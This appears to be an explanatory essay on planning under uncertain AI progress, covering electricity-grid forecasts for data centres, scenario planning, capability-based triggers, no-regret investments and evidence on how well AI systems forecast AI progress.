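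Suppose the country prepares for AI to use exactly 7% of its electricity, and total use stays near today's average of about 475 gigawatts. If AI needs 12%, the grid will be about 24 gigawatts short. If AI needs only 4.5%, about 12 gigawatts will be idle. The typical expert's forecast implies an even chance of either a shortfall at least that large or at least that much idle capacity.

The two outcomes also call for different actions. A utility that expects very high demand should start work on transmission lines immediately, because they take so long. One that expects low demand may be able to manage with its existing plants. Planning for 7% isn't a safe compromise, because it leaves the first utility with too little capacity and the second with too much.

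National figures don't show regional differences. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an independent research organisation, estimates that data centres already use more than 25% of Virginia's electricity and could use 41% to 59% by 2030. EPRI counts all data centres, while LEAP asked only about AI.

American utilities have planned for both too much demand and too little. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that demand would keep growing by 7% a year, doubling every ten years. A public power agency in Washington State began building five nuclear plants. Then the energy shocks of the 1970s broke the trend. The agency finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors. California had the opposite problem in August 2020,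 when a heatwave pushed demand above the level planners had prepared for, contributing to power cuts that affected nearly half a million people.

AI has usually progressed faster than expected, but some of the forecasts planners use today may still be too high. London Economics International (2025) argues that developers' business practices make forecasts of data-centre demand too high. Developers sometimes apply to several utilities for the same project and then withdraw the slower or costlier applications. So AI forecasters may underestimate what models will do while utilities overestimate how many data centres will open.

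### Preparing for several futures

Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND recommends using AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than planning around a single forecast. Defence planners already do this when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Electricity researchers also use scenarios. EPRI's three scenarios have all data centres using 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports that the lowest assumes most projects now under construction, and a quarter of those in advanced planning, will be operating by then. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead varies how long the rapid growth that followed ChatGPT will last. The growth lasts two years in one scenario, like the dot-com boom, five years in another, like the spread of personal computers,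 and eight years or more in the third, like the industrial expansion of the late 19th century.

A utility can check each possible plan against every scenario. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that if a new power plant is needed in seven of nine scenarios, building it may be a safe choice, and the utility can then look for ways to limit the damage in the other two.

But the count of seven out of nine depends on which scenarios the planners chose, so it isn't a 78% probability. If they added three more with low growth, it would become seven out of twelve, even with no new evidence about AI. The utility still has to judge how likely each future is before it can decide how much to spend preparing for it. Scenarios also go out of date. EPRI's latest estimate for 2030 is about 60% higher than the one it made two years earlier.

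Scenario planning takes staff time, and some of the preparations will turn out to be unnecessary. Sarma and colleagues think it is worth preparing for inconvenient futures anyway, because the same tools often help in easier ones. They also point out that an official can't learn from a forecast alone, such as a 20% chance of some event, whether a policy would change that chance. They would rather have forecasters estimate what would happen under each policy.

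### Waiting for a measured capability

A government or company can decide in advance what it will do when a test shows that AI has reached a certain level, without guessing when that will happen. People who expect that level in 2027 can agree to the same rule as people who expect it in 2045. OpenAI's danger ratings, mentioned earlier, work roughly like this, since a model rated high needs stronger safeguards before release.

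It is hard to write a rule that people can't dispute later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their late-date scenarios once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt's agents did months of useful work on two large projects, but the code was low-quality. Officials could argue that this did or didn't meet the condition, depending on whether they wanted to act.

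Sarma and colleagues' other example is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders would find that even harder to verify, because companies hold most of the evidence and may redact it, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. A company that measures its own models may also prefer a test that delays an expensive obligation. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to pay for evaluation outside the leading laboratories.

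Measurement error also makes planning harder. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it would have been unclear whether a rule that takes effect at 24 hours applied. Using the top of the interval would make the rule take effect too early more often, and using the bottom would make it take effect too late more often. It is better to decide which figure to use when writing the rule than after a result comes in.

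The trigger also has to come early enough for people to respond. If a response takes L months and the time horizon doubles every d months, the trigger should be set at

dangerous horizon × 2^(−L/d).

If a response takes a year, the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous horizon if doublings take four months, but at about three-tenths if they take seven. If a government chooses three-tenths and doublings actually take four months, it will have about seven months to do a year's work. If it chooses one-eighth and doublings take seven months, it will have 21 months and will start nine months earlier than it needs to. A trigger therefore reduces the disagreement about dates but doesn't remove it, because people still have to agree on roughly how fast AI is improving.

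Triggers hardly work for power plants. If a plant takes four years to build and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon will double twelve times during construction, so the trigger would have to be set at about one four-thousandth of the horizon that mattered. Triggers are much better suited to decisions that people can carry out in weeks, such as holding back a release or restricting who may use a model.

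### Choices that make sense either way

Sometimes people with very different forecasts should make the same choice. A preparation that costs c now and saves s if AI demand is high is worth buying when the probability of high demand is greater than

c / s.

For example, a utility could spend $50 million on the route and permits for a transmission line. If demand is high, having these ready will save $500 million by allowing the utility to build sooner, so the preparation is worthwhile if high demand is more than 10% likely. Building the whole line now would cost $1 billion and bring benefits of $2.5 billion if demand is high and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if high demand is more than 40% likely.

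A sceptic who puts the chance at 15% and an optimist who puts it at 60% disagree about building the line, but both should pay for the permits. They can stop arguing about AI for the moment and revisit the larger decision when they know more. (The figures are invented, and a real utility would also have to consider how long the permits last.)

In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio added requirements for data centres that wanted to connect to its grid, and the requests in its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Such requirements are useful under almost any forecast of AI's electricity use, because a utility shouldn't build for projects that nobody intends to finish. Upfront deposits can discourage applications for those projects, and a "take-or-pay" contract requires a data centre to compensate the utility for power it promised to use but didn't.

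These rules also have drawbacks. Deposits are harder for small developers to afford than for Google or Amazon, and some of the 17 gigawatts that left AEP Ohio's queue may have been real projects that went to another state. A take-or-pay contract also protects the utility only if the customer can pay. If demand for AI collapsed, several heavily indebted data-centre companies could fail at once, just when the utility needed their money. Other customers would then probably bear the cost.

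Keeping a choice reversible can also mean acting late. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments adjust their workforce policies in response to observed effects, such as job losses. This avoids spending money on mass unemployment that never happens, but if it does happen, help will arrive after people have lost their jobs. Governments could shorten the delay by passing the law and setting up the payment system now, then starting payments only if unemployment rises.

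### Evidence that could bring the camps together

All these methods take the disagreement as given. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in 2025 to learn what evidence might reduce it. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. They then said what their estimates would be if AI achieved various results by 2027.

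The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines hardware with better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

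The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The gap nearly closed under one hypothetical result, in which AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. In that case, the experts' median would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

High scores on RE-Bench, whose research problems take people about a day, would change participants' forecasts little. Many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027, and a result that people expect can't change their minds much. A forecaster's present probability is the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. So if someone is 90% sure that AI will pass a test, a pass can raise their 20% forecast to at most 20%/0.9, or about 22%. One participant also doubted that RE-Bench captures novelty and open-ended planning,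 and another expected some training towards the test.

METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The forecasts support this only if AI succeeds. If both groups thought success was 30% likely, then by the same averaging rule, failure would lower the superforecasters' 8% to about 4% and leave the experts at about 20%, so the gap would grow from 12 points to 16. Even if the experts had been 90% sure of success, failure would lower their forecast only to about 16%. This calculation treats each group's median as one person's belief, which is a rough approximation, and METR warns that results from so few people are fragile.

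AI doesn't seem to have met the condition yet, given how poorly models did when METR had them design new evaluations. A proper test could compare AI with human researchers, but having three researchers attempt each of 20 month-long projects would take five years of working time, and developers might release several new models before the comparison was finished.

Better tests of models' research ability also wouldn't settle the disagreement about what happens to society. The survey asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought that such an acceleration would mean AGI had arrived and that AGI would transform energy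 use. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that transformation. To resolve this dispute, a government needs evidence about how quickly factories, power grids and laws can change.

### Could AI forecasters settle the argument?

AI systems are now very good at forecasting in general. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of them were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench scores predictions about data, such as share prices, and about questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, it would do at least this badly against them 41% of the time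 by chance.

The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams. It also points out that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the market prices it was shown.

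Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the concern about copying is reasonable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether ForecastBench's entrants did better than those prices. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse and none demonstrably did better, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't demonstrably beat the price either, so the result doesn't show that people forecast better than models. It does mean that a system could score very well on these questions without much judgment of its own.

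Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because it has professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The bot team scores zero if it does as well as the professionals and below zero if it does worse. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored −20.03. Metaculus reports that a similar team scored −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer score of −0.26, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

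#### Predicting scientific advances

Predicting research may be harder than predicting elections or car sales. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on CUSP, a set of questions based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the correct method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But when it had to say whether a described advance would happen, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Its predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late. Letting models search for information from before their training cutoff helped, but didn't solve the problem.

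These results are weaker evidence about forecasting than they look. Many of the yes-or-no questions require a model to distinguish a very specific finding from a slightly altered version. GPT-5.4 did about as badly on advances published before its training cutoff as on later ones, so the difficulty didn't come only from having to predict the future.

The dates are late partly because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten discoveries are each equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. A sensible forecaster gives a central date five years away for all of them. If a researcher then checks only the one that came in the first year, the forecaster looks more than four years too late, even though the forecasts were sound. The models were also general-purpose, not specialised systems like Cassi AI's.

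#### Why accuracy may not carry over to AI

There is more direct evidence that AI forecasters have trouble predicting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. That miss alone could be bad luck, but it was one of many in the same direction.

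Habits that usually improve forecasts may be partly responsible. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", since the world usually changes slowly. This works for most elections and wars, but it will make forecasts too low in a field where change has been fast and has sometimes sped up.

A high overall score can hide this weakness. If one question in twenty is about AI, making errors twice as large on those questions as on the others raises a forecaster's average error by only 5%. Copying markets doesn't help with many questions about AI in the 2030s, because they have no active market. Like superforecasters, AI systems have mostly shown their accuracy on questions that resolve within months.

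Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as how many data centres would open if a utility demanded a deposit. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Utilities with the most applications may be the most likely to demand deposits, so deposits could be associated with more construction even if they discouraged it.

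The institute is investigating this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, then compare the forecast effect of that decision with what actually happens. Nobody can replay Ohio's electricity market this way, but the forecasts are cheap enough that a planner could ask several AI systems the same questions about AI every month, record the answers, and score them separately from answers on other subjects. Within a year or two, the scores would show whether the systems had stopped underestimating AI. Until then, neither camp has much reason to let the systems' forecasts settle the disagreement.
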